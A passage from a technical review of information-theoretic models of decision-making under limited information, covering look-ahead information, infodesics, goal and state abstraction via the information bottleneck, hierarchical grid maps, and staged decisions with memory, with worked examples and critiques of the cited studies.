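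Naftali Tishby and Polani had earlier defined a similar running total, information-to-go. It includes the information in the agent's later decisions and in the environment's response, which depends on how actions change the state. It takes the present action as given, so it leaves out the information used to choose that action. Look-ahead information includes the present choice but not the environment's response. Van Dijk considers it important to include the present choice because an agent often has to use more information now to save some later, as the driver does at the roundabout.

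### Avoiding uncertain ground and clearing obstacles

Van Dijk and Polani tested the idea on a lake, a grid of 40 by 17 cells that the agent must cross from west to east. Each step is a jump north-east, east or south-east. The agent loses 1 point per jump, or 10 if it lands in the water. There are two land paths, but a strip of water cuts off the southern one. Between them are two paths of lily pads. Half of all jumps from a lily pad land one cell too far north or south, so an agent on the pads must watch its position closely to stay dry. On land, it has more than one safe move in every cell.

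The northern land path and both lily-pad paths allow optimal performance. An agent that minimised information one step at a time was equally likely to take the northern land path or the lily pads next to it. An agent that looked ahead took the land path whenever it could. Van Dijk and Polani found that looking ahead cut state information by 25%, from 1.04 to 0.78 bits per step, with the same performance. One drawback was that the agent needed more information in its first five steps to get onto the right path.

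The other scenario is a circular track with three lanes and six obstacles. A robot earns a reward for every lap and can either steer around an obstacle or push it down without losing any reward. After each lap, an obstacle that is down has a 10% chance of coming back up. Van Dijk compared three optimal policies:

| Policy | State information per step (bits) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the best actions | 1.83 | Sometimes pushes obstacles, sometimes steers around them |
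| Least information one step at a time | 0.45 | Avoids the cells with obstacles |
| Least look-ahead information | 0.13 | Stays in one lane and keeps its two obstacles down |

Under the last policy, the robot changes its surroundings to make its later decisions easier, although doing so doesn't increase its reward. A robot that learned from experience, without knowing the rules of the track in advance, learned the same behaviour. It rarely pushed obstacles at first, because pushing was an unusual action and so required a lot of information. It pushed more often once it had learned how much information this would save later, eventually making about two pushes per 100 steps.

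These effects depend on how much the agent's present choice affects the situations it meets later. If an obstacle comes back up with probability q after each lap, it stays down for 1/q laps on average. Ignoring discounting, pushing it down is worthwhile if the extra information needed is less than 1/q times the information saved per lap, or ten times when q is 10%. Van Dijk expects the robot to stop clearing obstacles if they return too quickly, and the agent at the lake to lose its preference for land if a shorter crossing gives it fewer chances to fall in. A low discount factor should have the same effect because it gives future savings less weight.

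Looking ahead also helps less when the agent is allowed to perform worse. At the lake, the best expected utility is −19. The saving from looking ahead fell to about 10% at a utility of −22.8 and disappeared at −25. When the penalty on information was highest, the agent that looked ahead did slightly worse than the short-sighted one. Van Dijk and Polani suggest that the algorithm may have settled in a local minimum, or that look-ahead information is an incomplete estimate of how present actions affect the total.

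### Distances that include information

In both scenarios the agent has one fixed task. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022), in *A space of goals*, applied similar reasoning to journeys between every pair of cells in a grid, and treated the result as a kind of distance. The cost of travelling from w to g is

F(w→g) = expected number of steps + D(w→g) / β

D, which Archer and colleagues call decision information, is the state information the agent uses over the whole journey. It follows the same recursion as look-ahead information, but without a discount. The default behaviour in D is the agent's average behaviour over the cells it passes through on its way to g from a random starting cell. They call the total cost the free energy. At β = 100, one bit of information adds as much to the free energy as a hundredth of a step, and at β = 0.01 it adds as much as a hundred steps.

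The amount of information the agent uses can depend on the direction of travel, unlike the number of steps. In a grid of 5 by 5 cells with four moves, the agent uses 5.42 bits to get from a corner to the centre at β = 100, but only 1.42 bits to get from the centre to a corner. It must steer precisely to reach the centre, whereas the walls keep it from overshooting a corner.

Archer and colleagues drew maps of an 11 by 11 grid with eight possible moves, placing cells close together if the cost of travelling between them was low. At β = 100 the map looks like the original grid. As β falls, the corners move closer together, and at β = 0.1 the map looks like a net wrapped around a ball. A flat map can show only one distance between two cells, so they averaged the costs of travelling in each direction, which hides the difference between them.

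The corners move together only because an agent that hits a wall loses only a step. If collisions were heavily penalized, an agent with little information would have to stay away from the walls, and Archer and colleagues expect that the corners would then move apart.

### Infodesics and pivot states

An ordinary shortest path is also a shortest path to every cell along it. A traveller who is heading due north and learns that they must also call at a village on the way can keep to the same course. Mathematicians call such paths geodesics, and Archer and colleagues define an infodesic by extending this property to costs that include information. It is a sequence of states for which the direct journey costs exactly as much as the separate legs:

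F(w₀→g) = F(w₀→w₁) + F(w₁→w₂) + … + F(wₙ→g)

The states in the sequence need not be neighbours. When using information carries a high penalty, the best policy is usually somewhat random, and there may be no intermediate states that satisfy the equation exactly. Archer and colleagues therefore allowed a small difference between the equation's two sides and searched all sequences of three, four or five states in a 7 by 7 grid.

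At β = 0.07, the most common intermediate states were the corners, followed by cells along the edges and diagonals. Archer and colleagues call such places pivot states or hubs. They are very different from bottleneck states, because the grid has no doorways and, since the agent can move in eight directions, no shortest route between two other cells passes through a corner. A method that ranks cells by traffic would put the corners last. Pivot states also don't have to be information transitions, because D counts only information about the agent's position.

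Mountaineers use a similar technique in poor visibility. To reach a hut beside a fence, they aim for a point on the fence well to the east of the hut. When they get to the fence, they know the hut lies to the west and can follow the fence to it. This route is longer than the direct one, but they never have to know exactly where they are.

### When a stop makes the journey cheaper

With ordinary distances, a stop on the way can never make a journey shorter. If it did, the agent could take the same route without calling it a stop, and that would be the direct journey. Archer and colleagues found that this rule, the triangle inequality, can fail when the cost includes information. They calculated the cost of several journeys in the 7 by 7 grid, with a separate policy for each leg:

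| β | Journey | Intermediate stops | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | From one corner to the next along an edge | The cell diagonally next to the destination | −0.05% |
| 0.07 | From the far side to a cell diagonally next to the centre | The corner nearest the destination | −18.7% |
| 0.07 | From a corner to the same cell | The corner nearest the destination, then a cell on the diagonal | −19.7% |
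| 0.01 | From a corner to the next cell along the edge | The cell diagonally next to the starting corner | −85% |

In the last three cases, the paper's subtraction is in the wrong order, but the text makes clear that the stops lower the cost.

The 85% saving is on a journey that needs only one step. Because each bit of information counts as much as 100 steps, the agent must behave in nearly the same way everywhere, and the moves that bring it to the destination from most of the grid run into a wall in this corner. It makes the correct move with a probability of only about 1.6% per step. The direct journey has a total cost of 73.9, of which about 15 is for 0.15 bits of information and the rest is mostly time lost in the corner. If the agent first aims for the cell diagonally next to the corner and then for the destination, the total cost falls to 10.92, although the shortest route through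 that cell takes two steps instead of one.

Much of this saving depends on assuming that the agent may start anywhere in the grid, so the default has to suit every starting cell. If the agent always started in this corner, its default could be to move towards the destination. It would then arrive in one step without using any state information, and would have no reason to stop on the way.

A stop also gives no saving if the agent can always tell from its position which leg it is on. Archer and colleagues prove that the triangle inequality can still hold in that case. One can combine the policies for the separate legs into a single policy for the whole journey, which is always possible when β is very large and the agent never visits a cell twice. The inequality fails when the agent may pass through the same cell on different legs and has to act differently there each time, because its position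 then no longer determines which policy it should follow.

The calculation does not count the information the agent needs to recognise that it has reached the stop, remember which leg it is on and act accordingly. In the 85% example, the stop reduces the total cost by the equivalent of about 63 steps, or 0.63 bits at β = 0.01. If keeping track of the current leg took more than 0.63 bits over the whole journey, the stop would increase the total cost. An agent without memory would have to check which leg it is on at every decision, so even a small amount of information per check would add up.

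Archer and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable cost for switching policies included, splitting a journey into separate legs would never lower its total cost. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they consider it possible that using several policies sometimes does lower the total, even with the switching cost included. The answer depends on how one measures the switching cost, a question they left for future work.

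## Abstraction as compression of goals and situations

An agent that lacks the information to tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both. Abstraction here means treating different goals or states alike because telling them apart is not worth the information. So far it has appeared only as a side effect of choosing a policy, as when an agent at the edge of a grid world moves inwards for almost every goal. One can also study abstraction directly by giving the agent an internal variable of limited capacity, called a compressed variable, and calculating what information it should keep.

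### Two ways to decide what to keep

Rate-distortion theory starts from a measure of error. Shannon developed it for messages that have to pass through a channel too narrow to carry them in full. Let X be the original and X̂ its compressed description, and let the distortion d(x,x̂) be the penalty for describing x as x̂. The rate-distortion function gives the least information the description must contain if the average distortion is to stay within a limit D:

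R(D) = min I(X;X̂) over all p(x̂|x), subject to E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Space Emerges from What We Know*, applied this to an agent that has to describe its position in an open room of 10 by 10 cells. The distortion is the number of steps between the agent's real cell and the cell it names. An exact description takes 6.64 bits. With almost no information, the agent can only name one of the four middle cells, and it is wrong by 5 steps on average. With 0.79 bits, the average error falls to 3.3 steps, and the cells it names spread out from the middle so that each one stands for the cells around it.

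This approach requires someone to say how bad each error is. The information bottleneck method, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, replaces the measure of error with a second variable Y, about which the compressed variable C has to be informative:

minimise I(X;C) over all p(c|x), subject to a required value of I(C;Y)

C receives only X, so any information it has about Y must come through X. In the earlier example of four equally likely rooms, two to the agent's left and two to its right, let X be the room and Y the turn. A variable that records only "left" or "right" keeps 1 of the 2 bits of information about the room but all the information about the turn.

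The solution has the same form as the policies in the earlier sections:

p(c|x) = p(c) exp[ −β KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|c) ) ] / Z(x)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log (p/q), which is zero when two probability distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. Here it measures how poorly the average prediction for group c fits the member x. Two values of X therefore tend to fall in the same group if they lead to similar predictions about Y, even if they differ in other ways. The designer no longer has to choose a measure of error, but still has to choose Y.

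### Situations that merge as information becomes dearer

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, investigated the hypothesis that abstraction is a consequence of limited information-processing power. In their simplest model, an agent observes a state and takes a single action, with no later steps to consider. It has to

maximise E[U(W,A)] − I(W;A)/β over all policies p(a|w)

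They arrived at this objective from a model of search. The agent has a default behaviour p₀(a), and pays for each departure from it in proportion to KL(p(a|w) ‖ p₀(a)). The average of this divergence over all states equals

I(W;A) + KL( p(a) ‖ p₀(a) )

where p(a) is the agent's average behaviour. The second term is zero when the default equals the average behaviour, so that is the cheapest default, and the remaining cost is the mutual information. The best policy has the same form as the one for goal information, except that the agent adjusts its default to the state instead of the goal.

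The search model also gives a reason for measuring effort in bits. Suppose the agent draws candidate actions at random from its default and accepts each with a probability that rises with the action's utility. The average number of draws per decision is then at least the exponential of the divergence. For example, if the default gives thirteen actions equal probability and the agent always needs one particular action, it has to make at least thirteen draws on average.

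Genewein and colleagues illustrated the model with a system that recommends an item to a customer based on one they have bought. There are thirteen items in four categories (computers, small appliances, fruit and baking), which form two super-categories, electrical goods and food. For each item bought, one specific recommendation, such as a sleeve for a laptop, has a utility of 3. The best-selling item in the same category has a utility of 2.2, and the best-selling item in the same super-category has a utility of 1.6.

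One can see why distinctions disappear in stages by comparing four fixed rules. Suppose that all thirteen items are equally likely and that recommendations of any other kind are worth nothing. The last four columns give the utility minus the cost of information, calculated with natural logarithms:

| Rule | Utility | Information (bits) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
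| Best-selling food item for everyone | 0.86 | 0 | **0.86** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Best-seller of the super-category | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.22 | **0.91** | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| Best-seller of the category | 2.20 | 1.99 | −0.56 | 0.82 | **1.14** | 1.74 |
| Specific item | 3.00 | 3.70 | −2.13 | 0.44 | 1.03 | **2.15** |

When β is 3, the system benefits from distinguishing a laptop from a monitor. At 1.3 it does better to treat both as computers, at 1 as electrical goods, and at 0.5 it does best to ignore the purchase altogether. The optimal policy can mix recommendations at random, so it may change at quite different values of β from those at which one fixed rule starts to outperform another. In the simulation at β = 1.3, the system recommended the category's best-seller for all but three items.

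The entropy of the recommendations, H(A), stayed flat over long stretches and changed sharply between them as Genewein and colleagues raised β. On each flat stretch, the system used the same set of recommendations and only became more consistent in using them. Most of these stretches corresponded to a level of abstraction.

However, the levels were already present in the list of actions. Without the best-sellers, there would be thirteen specific recommendations, each with utility 3 for one item and 0 for the others. By symmetry, the best policy would give the right recommendation with probability e^(3β)/(e^(3β) + 12) and spread the rest evenly over the other twelve. That probability is 0.80 at β = 1.3 and 0.27 at β = 0.5. The system would make more mistakes as β fell, but it would never treat laptops and monitors as one group, because no action would be good for both. Genewein and colleagues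 stress that the abstractions depend on the utility function. When information is more limited, the agent makes fewer of the available distinctions, and the utilities determine which ones it gives up first.

### Two ways to compress a goal

The recommender compresses the situation, whereas van Dijk's thesis compressed the goal to G̃, so that the agent knows only which of a small number of groups its goal belongs to. He fixed the number of groups in advance and used two versions of the information bottleneck method, which differ in what G̃ has to be informative about.

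In the first version, G̃ has to help select the action:

minimise I(G;G̃) over all p(g̃|g), subject to a required value of I(G̃;A|W)

A goal then tends to join a group if the agent would act similarly for both, averaged over the cells it might be in. (The exponent printed in the thesis omits the factor −β. Without that factor, a goal would be most likely to join the group that fits it worst.) Calculating this, like calculating new goal information, requires a policy for every goal.

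Van Dijk tested the method on his six-room world with the required information set as high as possible. The method put each goal cell in exactly one group. Each group was a connected area, and the borders between groups tended to lie at the doorways. With six groups, the division matched the rooms especially well.

The reason is that walls affect how the agent has to move. An agent outside its goal's room can usually ignore where in that room the goal lies. But if a wall separates two adjacent goal cells, an agent in either room has to head for the doorway to reach one goal and stay in the room to reach the other. Two such goals therefore require different moves in many more cells than two goals in the same room do.

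In the second version, the compressed goal has to make the agent's position informative:

minimise I(G;G̃) over all p(g̃|g), subject to a required value of I(W;A|G̃)

Van Dijk compares this to taking the stairs. Knowing the current floor does not help someone choose between up and down unless they also have some idea of the target floor. In a world of nine rooms, the groups he obtained this way often extended through walls into neighbouring rooms. They lay fairly evenly around the centre, and with enough groups, a small one marked the centre itself. He interprets them as a global frame of reference that shows roughly where the goal lies and ignores local obstacles. He adds that the groups depend on what the agent can do. "North-eastern goals" is a meaningful group because the agent can move north and east, and useful groups would probably be difficult to form if its actions had less consistent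 effects.

The two versions are more closely related than the maps suggest. By the chain rule,

I(W;A|G̃) = I(G̃;A|W) + I(W;A) − I(G̃;A)

The middle term on the right does not depend on the grouping, so the second version uses the same measure as the first, minus the information the group gives about the action to an observer who does not know where the agent is. This difference does not refer to compass directions.

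A building with four floors shows what the last term can do. The agent starts on a random floor, has to reach a random floor, and can go up, go down or stop. There are two natural ways to divide the four target floors into pairs:

| Grouping of target floors | I(G̃;A∣W), first version (bits) | I(G̃;A) (bits) | I(W;A∣G̃), second version (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower two and upper two | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
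| Middle two and outer two | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |

The first version clearly favours grouping the floors into lower and upper. The second very slightly favours middle and outer floors, which do not indicate direction. In a very tall building, dividing the floors into a lower and an upper half scores higher under both versions; under the second, it scores 0.45 bits and the middle and outer grouping scores 0.39. Van Dijk's frame of reference therefore describes the groups in his worlds reasonably well, but the formula does not guarantee that groups will follow directions.

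### Counting rooms

Van Dijk chose the number of groups himself, and then looked for a way to tell which number suits a world best. With |G̃| groups, the compressed goal can hold at most log|G̃| bits. He measured how much of this capacity it uses:

use of capacity = I(G;G̃) / log|G̃|

In worlds with four, six and nine rooms, the ratio was highest when there were as many groups as rooms. He suggests that these groupings are natural abstractions of the environment. In an asymmetric world with six rooms, the ratio was highest with seven groups. The seventh group came from splitting the large north-eastern room in two, which made the groups more equal in size.

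The exception reveals what the ratio measures. When each goal belongs to exactly one group, the goal determines the group, so I(G;G̃) equals the entropy H(G̃). When all goals are equally likely, the probability of a group is its share of the cells. The ratio is then

H(G̃) / log|G̃| = −Σ s log s / log|G̃|

where s is each group's share of the cells. This is the normalised entropy of the group sizes. It equals 1 when all groups are the same size and is lower otherwise. Walls, doorways and actions do not occur in it, and can affect it only through the sizes of the groups.

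If the groups consist of whole rooms or halves of rooms, the ratio is easy to calculate:

| World | Groups | Use of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal rooms | 2 groups of three rooms | 1.000 |
| Six equal rooms | 3 groups of two rooms | 1.000 |
| Six equal rooms | 5 groups, one of them two rooms | 0.970 |
| Six equal rooms | 6 groups, one per room | 1.000 |
| Six equal rooms | 7 groups, one room split in half | 0.980 |
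| Six rooms, one twice as large as each of the others | 6 groups, one per room | 0.976 |
| Six rooms, one twice as large as each of the others | 7 groups, the large room split in half | 1.000 |

In the world with one large room, giving every room its own group scores lower than splitting the large room. The ratio therefore peaks at the number of rooms only if the rooms are about the same size. Even then, two or three groups could score as well as six in a six-room world, and which number scores highest would depend on details such as which group a doorway cell belongs to. Van Dijk found a secondary peak at three groups in his six-room world.

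The ratio can also be perfect when there is only one room. Catenacci Volpi and Polani used a related method to divide their open room of 10 by 10 cells into four groups. With suitable settings, the groups were equal in size, which would give a ratio of exactly 1.

All the variation in van Dijk's graphs falls between 0.97 and 1. With two groups, a 60/40 split already gives 0.97, so all the groupings shown are fairly even.

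The low points in these graphs are better evidence than the peaks. In a world without walls, the cells could be divided almost equally into five, six or seven groups, and the ratio would stay close to 1. If it drops at five and seven in a world of six equal rooms, something must be keeping the groups from being equal, most likely the walls. The ratio therefore supports the claim that the groups follow the rooms, which the maps already show. But it has little to do with what the agent needs. A more relevant way to choose the number of groups would be to measure how much I(G̃;A|W) increases with each additional group, since this is the information G̃ has to provide.

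### Spatial categories without goals

Catenacci Volpi and Polani asked whether an agent without goals could form categories such as rooms. In their method, the agent first forms an approximate description of its position using rate-distortion, with walking distance as the measure of error, so that a cell behind a wall counts as far away. The information bottleneck method then groups cells that have similar descriptions. Each step has its own trade-off parameter.

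They tried this on a 32 by 32 grid, divided by walls into four rooms of different sizes. With parameters of 0.6 for the first step and 3 for the second, each room became one group, and cells near a doorway belonged partly to the groups for both rooms. With parameters of 1.1 and 2, one group covered parts of two rooms, and another room was split between two groups. They explain that a low second parameter makes the method favour groups of equal size, whether or not these match the rooms.

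The first parameter can also be too high. If the agent describes its position perfectly, every cell has its own description, and no two cells are more alike than any other two. The information bottleneck method then groups cells at random. Neighbouring cells have something in common only if the agent is somewhat uncertain about where it is.

In a larger world of 16 rooms, Catenacci Volpi and Polani obtained groupings into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, and the boundaries followed the walls in every case. They also modelled a building with ten floors and a lift in which each floor travelled counts as three steps. With eleven groups, each floor formed its own group, and the eleventh consisted of the lift and the cells around its entrances. Those cells are on ten different floors, but the lift connects them.

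For these larger worlds, however, Catenacci Volpi and Polani chose the parameters to match the layout and also set the number of groups. The results show that limited information can produce rooms and floors as categories, but not that an agent would arrive at them without someone choosing the right settings. The walking distances used in the calculation also already reflect the walls. They acknowledge that one can view much of this as ordinary clustering by distance, expressed in the language of information theory.

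They see the advantage of that language in what it allows one to ask next, such as whether an agent can add detail to a coarse description without starting again. A description is successively refinable if adding bits to it gives the same accuracy as using the same total number of bits from the beginning. They tested this in a grid of 10 by 10 cells:

| Description of position | Information (bits) | Average error (steps) |
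|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.402 | 3.959 |
| Coarse, then refined | 0.402 + 4.241 | 0.470 |
| Fine from the start | 4.643 | 0.451 |

Here, building on the coarse description increased the error by only about 4%. Refinement without loss was rare and required a very coarse first description and a detailed second one. The loss was greatest when the two descriptions were similar in detail and both used at least half the bits of an exact one. An agent could therefore keep a rough map and a detailed map as two levels of one description, but many small refinements would be less efficient.

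*The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024), an economics paper, reports a related result. When a decision-maker has to store information in a limited number of bins, the best bins are convex, which means that anything lying between two members of a bin also belongs to it. Each bin also has a single representative object. Peter Gärdenfors had earlier proposed both features in his theory of concepts. Whether a category is convex depends on how one measures distance, because that determines what counts as "between". In the building with the lift, the eleventh group would not be convex on an ordinary floor plan, since it skips from floor to floor.

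### Maps with several levels of detail

A robot that plans a route can save effort by using a map that shows some areas in less detail than others. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) applies the trade-off between utility and information to such a robot. The robot has to cross a 4-by-4 grid with obstacles, from one corner to the opposite one. The grid also has a coarse level of four cells, each covering a 2-by-2 block of the small ones. Besides moving, the robot can switch between the coarse and fine levels.

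With unlimited resources, it stayed on the fine level throughout. As β fell, it began to plan on the coarse level and to choose the same action in many states. Larsson and colleagues compared a robot that could adapt its default behaviour with one whose default was fixed:

| β | Expected reward, adapted default | Expected reward, fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.22 | −4.22 |
| 5 | −4.27 | −4.35 |
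| 0.5 | −4.33 | −7.39 |
| 0.05 | −10.5 | −11 |

At β = 0.5, adapting the default recovers almost all of the performance that the other robot loses. The robot shifts to the coarse level most clearly at β = 0.05, where it performs about as badly as if it had hit an obstacle, which carries a 10-point penalty. So in this example, coarse planning occurs alongside poor performance and does little to prevent it.

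Larsson and colleagues chose the large cells and set the penalties for moving and switching levels, so the robot decides only when to use the coarse level. They nevertheless describe the abstractions as arising from the robot's limited resources and not from the designer. The penalty is 0.55 points for a small move, 0.15 for a large one, about 2 for switching up and 1 for switching down. The six small moves that separate the two corners therefore add up to 3.3 points, about the same as switching up, making two large moves and switching down again. Slightly different penalties could have made one level or the other more attractive at every β.

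Later work lets the calculation choose the cells as well. The algorithm in *Q-Search Trees* (2019), known as Q-tree search, starts with the whole map as one square. It can split any square into four equal ones, split those again, and so on down to the smallest cells. Let W be the smallest cell in which a point lies, T the square of the finished map that contains it, and Y whether the cell is occupied by an obstacle. The best map is the one that

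minimises I(T;W) − β I(T;Y)

This is the information bottleneck method, restricted so that every group is a square from the tree. Suppose a square contains four small cells, two certainly blocked and two certainly free. Splitting it adds 2 bits about location and 1 bit about obstacles, each multiplied by the probability of being in that square. The split is worthwhile if β is greater than 2. If all four cells have the same probability of being blocked, splitting adds no information about obstacles and is never worthwhile.

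The algorithm cannot evaluate each split separately. On a chessboard of 4 by 4 cells with blocked and free cells alternating, the first split gives four squares that are each half blocked, so it gives no information about obstacles. Only the second round of splits separates blocked cells from free ones. Together, the two rounds add 4 bits about location and 1 bit about obstacles, so they are worthwhile if β is greater than 4. A method that considered only the first split would always stop there. Q-tree search therefore works upwards from the smallest cells. Each square's value is the net gain from splitting it and then treating its parts in the best way, or zero if that gain is negative.

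*Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints* (2020) used maps of this kind to simplify path planning for agents with different resources. A robot's designer may know how much information about obstacles the map must contain, but not which β will produce it. *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) examined when the two ways of stating the problem are equivalent, and developed methods for choosing β from the required amount of information.

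The chessboard shows why they can differ. If the map must contain half a bit about obstacles, the solution that uses the least information about location splits the board into four and then splits two of the quarters, which takes 3 bits. No value of β leads to this map, because the undivided board is best when β is below 4 and the fully detailed one is best when β is above 4. The sharp transitions that appear as β changes may therefore skip the maps that best suit a particular requirement.

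These maps also differ from van Dijk's groups in what they preserve. Their relevant variable is the presence of obstacles, regardless of where the robot is going, so a distant corner full of obstacles may appear in great detail even if no route leads there. Van Dijk's groups depend on how the agent acts, and would leave out any detail that does not affect its moves.

Finding the best map can require a lot of computation. Q-tree search must evaluate every possible square before it returns a map, and a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells has about 1.4 million possible squares. *A Sample-Based Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Compression of Probabilistic Occupancy Grids* (Jin and Larsson, 2026) replaces the full calculation with random sampling that concentrates on the most promising squares. A robot can stop the sampling at any time and still have a usable map, although it may not be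 the best one. The objective counts bits only for the finished map, not the computation needed to find it, so an agent with little computing power may have to settle for a map that scores worse on the objective.

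## When it pays to decide in stages

A hospital usually sends a patient to a department before anyone decides on a treatment. The choice of department is an intermediate decision, O, that narrows which action (here, the treatment) will follow. Deciding in stages like this may save effort, and the chain rule for mutual information shows which savings are possible.

Together, the intermediate decision and the action reflect a certain amount of information about the state, I(W;O,A). One can count this amount starting with either of them:

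I(W;O) + I(W;A|O) = I(W;A) + I(W;O|A)

The left side adds the information an agent uses to make the intermediate decision and the further information it needs to choose the action. On the right, I(W;A) is the information the agent would use to choose the same actions in a single stage. The last term is the information the intermediate decision gives about the state beyond what the action gives. This term is never negative, so deciding in stages never lowers the total information the agent uses.

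Suppose there are four equally common illnesses, each with its own treatment. Two treatments are operations and two are drugs. A doctor who decides everything at once uses 2 bits. If one doctor chooses between an operation and a drug and another picks the specific treatment, each uses 1 bit and the total is still 2. If the first doctor also sorts patients into two equally large age groups, although age has no bearing on the treatment, the first decision uses 2 bits and the total rises to 3. The additional bit is I(W;O|A).

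Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Hierarchical Behaviours* that there is no additional information if the action fully determines either the intermediate decision or the state. The exact condition is slightly weaker, requiring only that the intermediate decision give no further information about the state once the action is known.

### Two stages in a grid world

Splitting a decision into stages may reduce the information each stage needs, even if it cannot reduce the total. Van Dijk measured this in a grid world with one fixed goal and all cells equally likely. An agent that picks its move in one stage needs 1.39 bits of state information per step to perform optimally. He added an intermediate decision with two possible values and looked for the least information it must contain for a given amount of information used in the second stage.

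In his model, the intermediate decision does not influence the move. The agent follows the same policy as before, and O is a hint that the second stage can read instead of examining the state in full. It follows that

I(W;A|O) = I(W;A) − I(O;A)

Each bit of information that O provides about the move therefore reduces the information required in the second stage by one bit. This makes the problem an information bottleneck, in which the state is the variable being compressed and the move is the relevant variable.

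When van Dijk divided the load evenly between two stages, each needed 0.819 bits, about 41% less than the single stage. Together they needed 1.64 bits, about 0.25 more than the single stage. By the formula above, the first stage took in 0.82 bits about the state and supplied only 0.57 bits about the move.

In the first stage, O had one value wherever the agent should go east and the other wherever it should go west. Its value was partly random where the agent had to go north or south. The second stage used its information to distinguish north from south. Van Dijk had specified two stages and two values, but not this division between the stages.

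The additional quarter of a bit comes from cells where two moves are equally good. In these cells, the policy picks a move at random, and the method sets O according to the probabilities of the moves, not the move the agent makes. For example, an agent may go north from one cell where east is equally good and from another where west is. O tends to differ between these cells, so it contains information about the agent's position that the move north does not. If the policy never chose at random, cells with the same move would have the same probabilities for O, and the additional information would be zero.

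An agent could avoid this increase in the total by letting the intermediate decision restrict the move. It could first choose between two pairs of moves, such as east or north and west or south, giving each pair the total probability its policy gives to those moves, and then choose a move from that pair. The policy as a whole would stay the same and the move would determine O, so the total would again be 1.39 bits. Neither stage would need more than 1 bit, because each chooses between two alternatives. The increase therefore comes from how the model treats O, and deciding in stages does not require it.

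Van Dijk and colleagues did let the intermediate decision influence the move, in a similar world where a single stage needs 1.27 bits. They searched for good policies with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. When it minimised only the total information, the first stage carried none. When they also penalised the larger of the two stages' information, the stages carried 0.83 and 0.98 bits.

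The total of 1.81 bits in this experiment is higher than it needs to be. Its score, the total plus the larger load, is 2.78. With an empty first stage, the total and the larger load would both be 1.27, giving a better score of 2.54. Unless a tiny difference in utility made up for this, the algorithm had not found the best solution. The experiment shows that two simpler stages can replace a more complex one, but not how much more information they require.

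### Why a price per bit is not enough

Suppose that a bit costs c₁ in the first stage and c₂ in the second. One might expect an agent to use both stages if their prices differ, but it never gains by doing so. Replacing both prices by the lower one cannot raise the cost, and the total information is at least I(W;A). So

c₁ I(W;O) + c₂ I(W;A|O) ≥ min(c₁,c₂) · I(W;A)

The agent can always reach this lower limit with only one working stage. If the second stage has the lower penalty per bit, the first can do nothing. If the first has the lower penalty, the intermediate decision can pick the action, so the second has nothing to do. Neither change affects which action the agent takes in each state, so its utility stays the same. When the penalties differ, splitting the work between both stages always puts the total penalty above the limit, because some bits go through the stage with the higher penalty.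 When they are equal, splitting the work can at best match the limit.

This explains why the first stage ended up empty when van Dijk and colleagues minimised only the total. A limit on information, however tight, does not by itself give an agent a reason to decide in stages. Some other reason is needed, and there are several it could be.

Deciding in stages can help when each part of the agent can handle only a limited amount of information. If no part can handle more than 1 bit, for example, a single stage cannot carry out a task that needs 1.39 bits, but two stages can.

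A penalty that rises with the load has a similar effect. If each part's penalty is the square of the number of bits it handles, the single stage in van Dijk's grid world has a penalty of 1.39², or 1.93. His two stages have a combined penalty of 2 × 0.819², or 1.34, even though they handle more bits in total. The penalty on the larger load in the evolutionary experiment also works this way.

The agent may also have few intermediate values to choose from. Even if the first stage takes fewer resources, it can supply at most 1 bit about the action when O has only two values. The second stage then has to supply at least the remaining 0.39 bits.

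Finally, an intermediate decision may hold for several steps. The agent then processes the information needed for that decision once and uses the result repeatedly, which can reduce the total processing as well as the load on each part.

### Remembering earlier decisions

The agent in the grid world forgets everything after each move and has to observe its state afresh. Much of what it observes is redundant, because its earlier moves already say something about where it is now. Van Dijk calculated how much state information it would need if it remembered some of its actions:

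| Memory | State information per step (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 |
| Last action, same policy | 1.14 |
| Last action, policy adapted to the memory | 1.07 |
| All past actions | 0.064 |

For the third row, he searched the optimal policies for those whose actions are easiest to predict from the previous action. For example, an agent might go east whenever it has just gone south. Making actions more predictable means the agent needs more information when it has no memory, 1.46 bits instead of 1.39. If it loses its memory at every second step, the best compromise requires 1.41 bits at steps without memory and 1.09 at steps with it, an average of 1.25.

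The 0.064 bits is less than 5% of what the agent needs without memory. Van Dijk notes that the drop is so large partly because the world is deterministic, meaning the same move from the same cell always has the same result. An agent that knows where it started and what it has done since can work out where it is.

Because the moves are deterministic, this figure would fall to zero in the long run. The starting cell and the past actions determine the present cell, so the state information an agent uses over its whole journey cannot exceed the information that identifies the starting cell, and this fixed amount averages out to almost nothing per step as the number of steps grows. A positive rate must come from something other than the moves, such as a new random starting cell after each arrival, or from a calculation over a limited number of steps. The 0.064 bits shows that memory can replace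 almost all observation in such a world, but we can learn little about the task from the exact number. If moves were unpredictable, old actions would soon stop being useful for working out the present cell.

### One decision for several steps

Remembering an intermediate decision combines memory with stages. Suppose that O is based on the state at step 1 and stays available at step 2, and that the policy itself does not change. The information needed over both steps is then

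I(W₁;O) + I(W₁;A₁|O) + I(W₂;A₂|O) = I(W₁;A₁) + I(W₂;A₂) + I(W₁;O) − I(O;A₁) − I(O;A₂)

The first two terms on the right are the information that an agent without stages or memory would use. The total is lower than that if O provides more information about the two actions, summed over both, than it contains about the state. This is possible because the same bit can inform both actions and so be counted twice. It can't happen with a single action, because O cannot provide more information about the action than it contains about the state.

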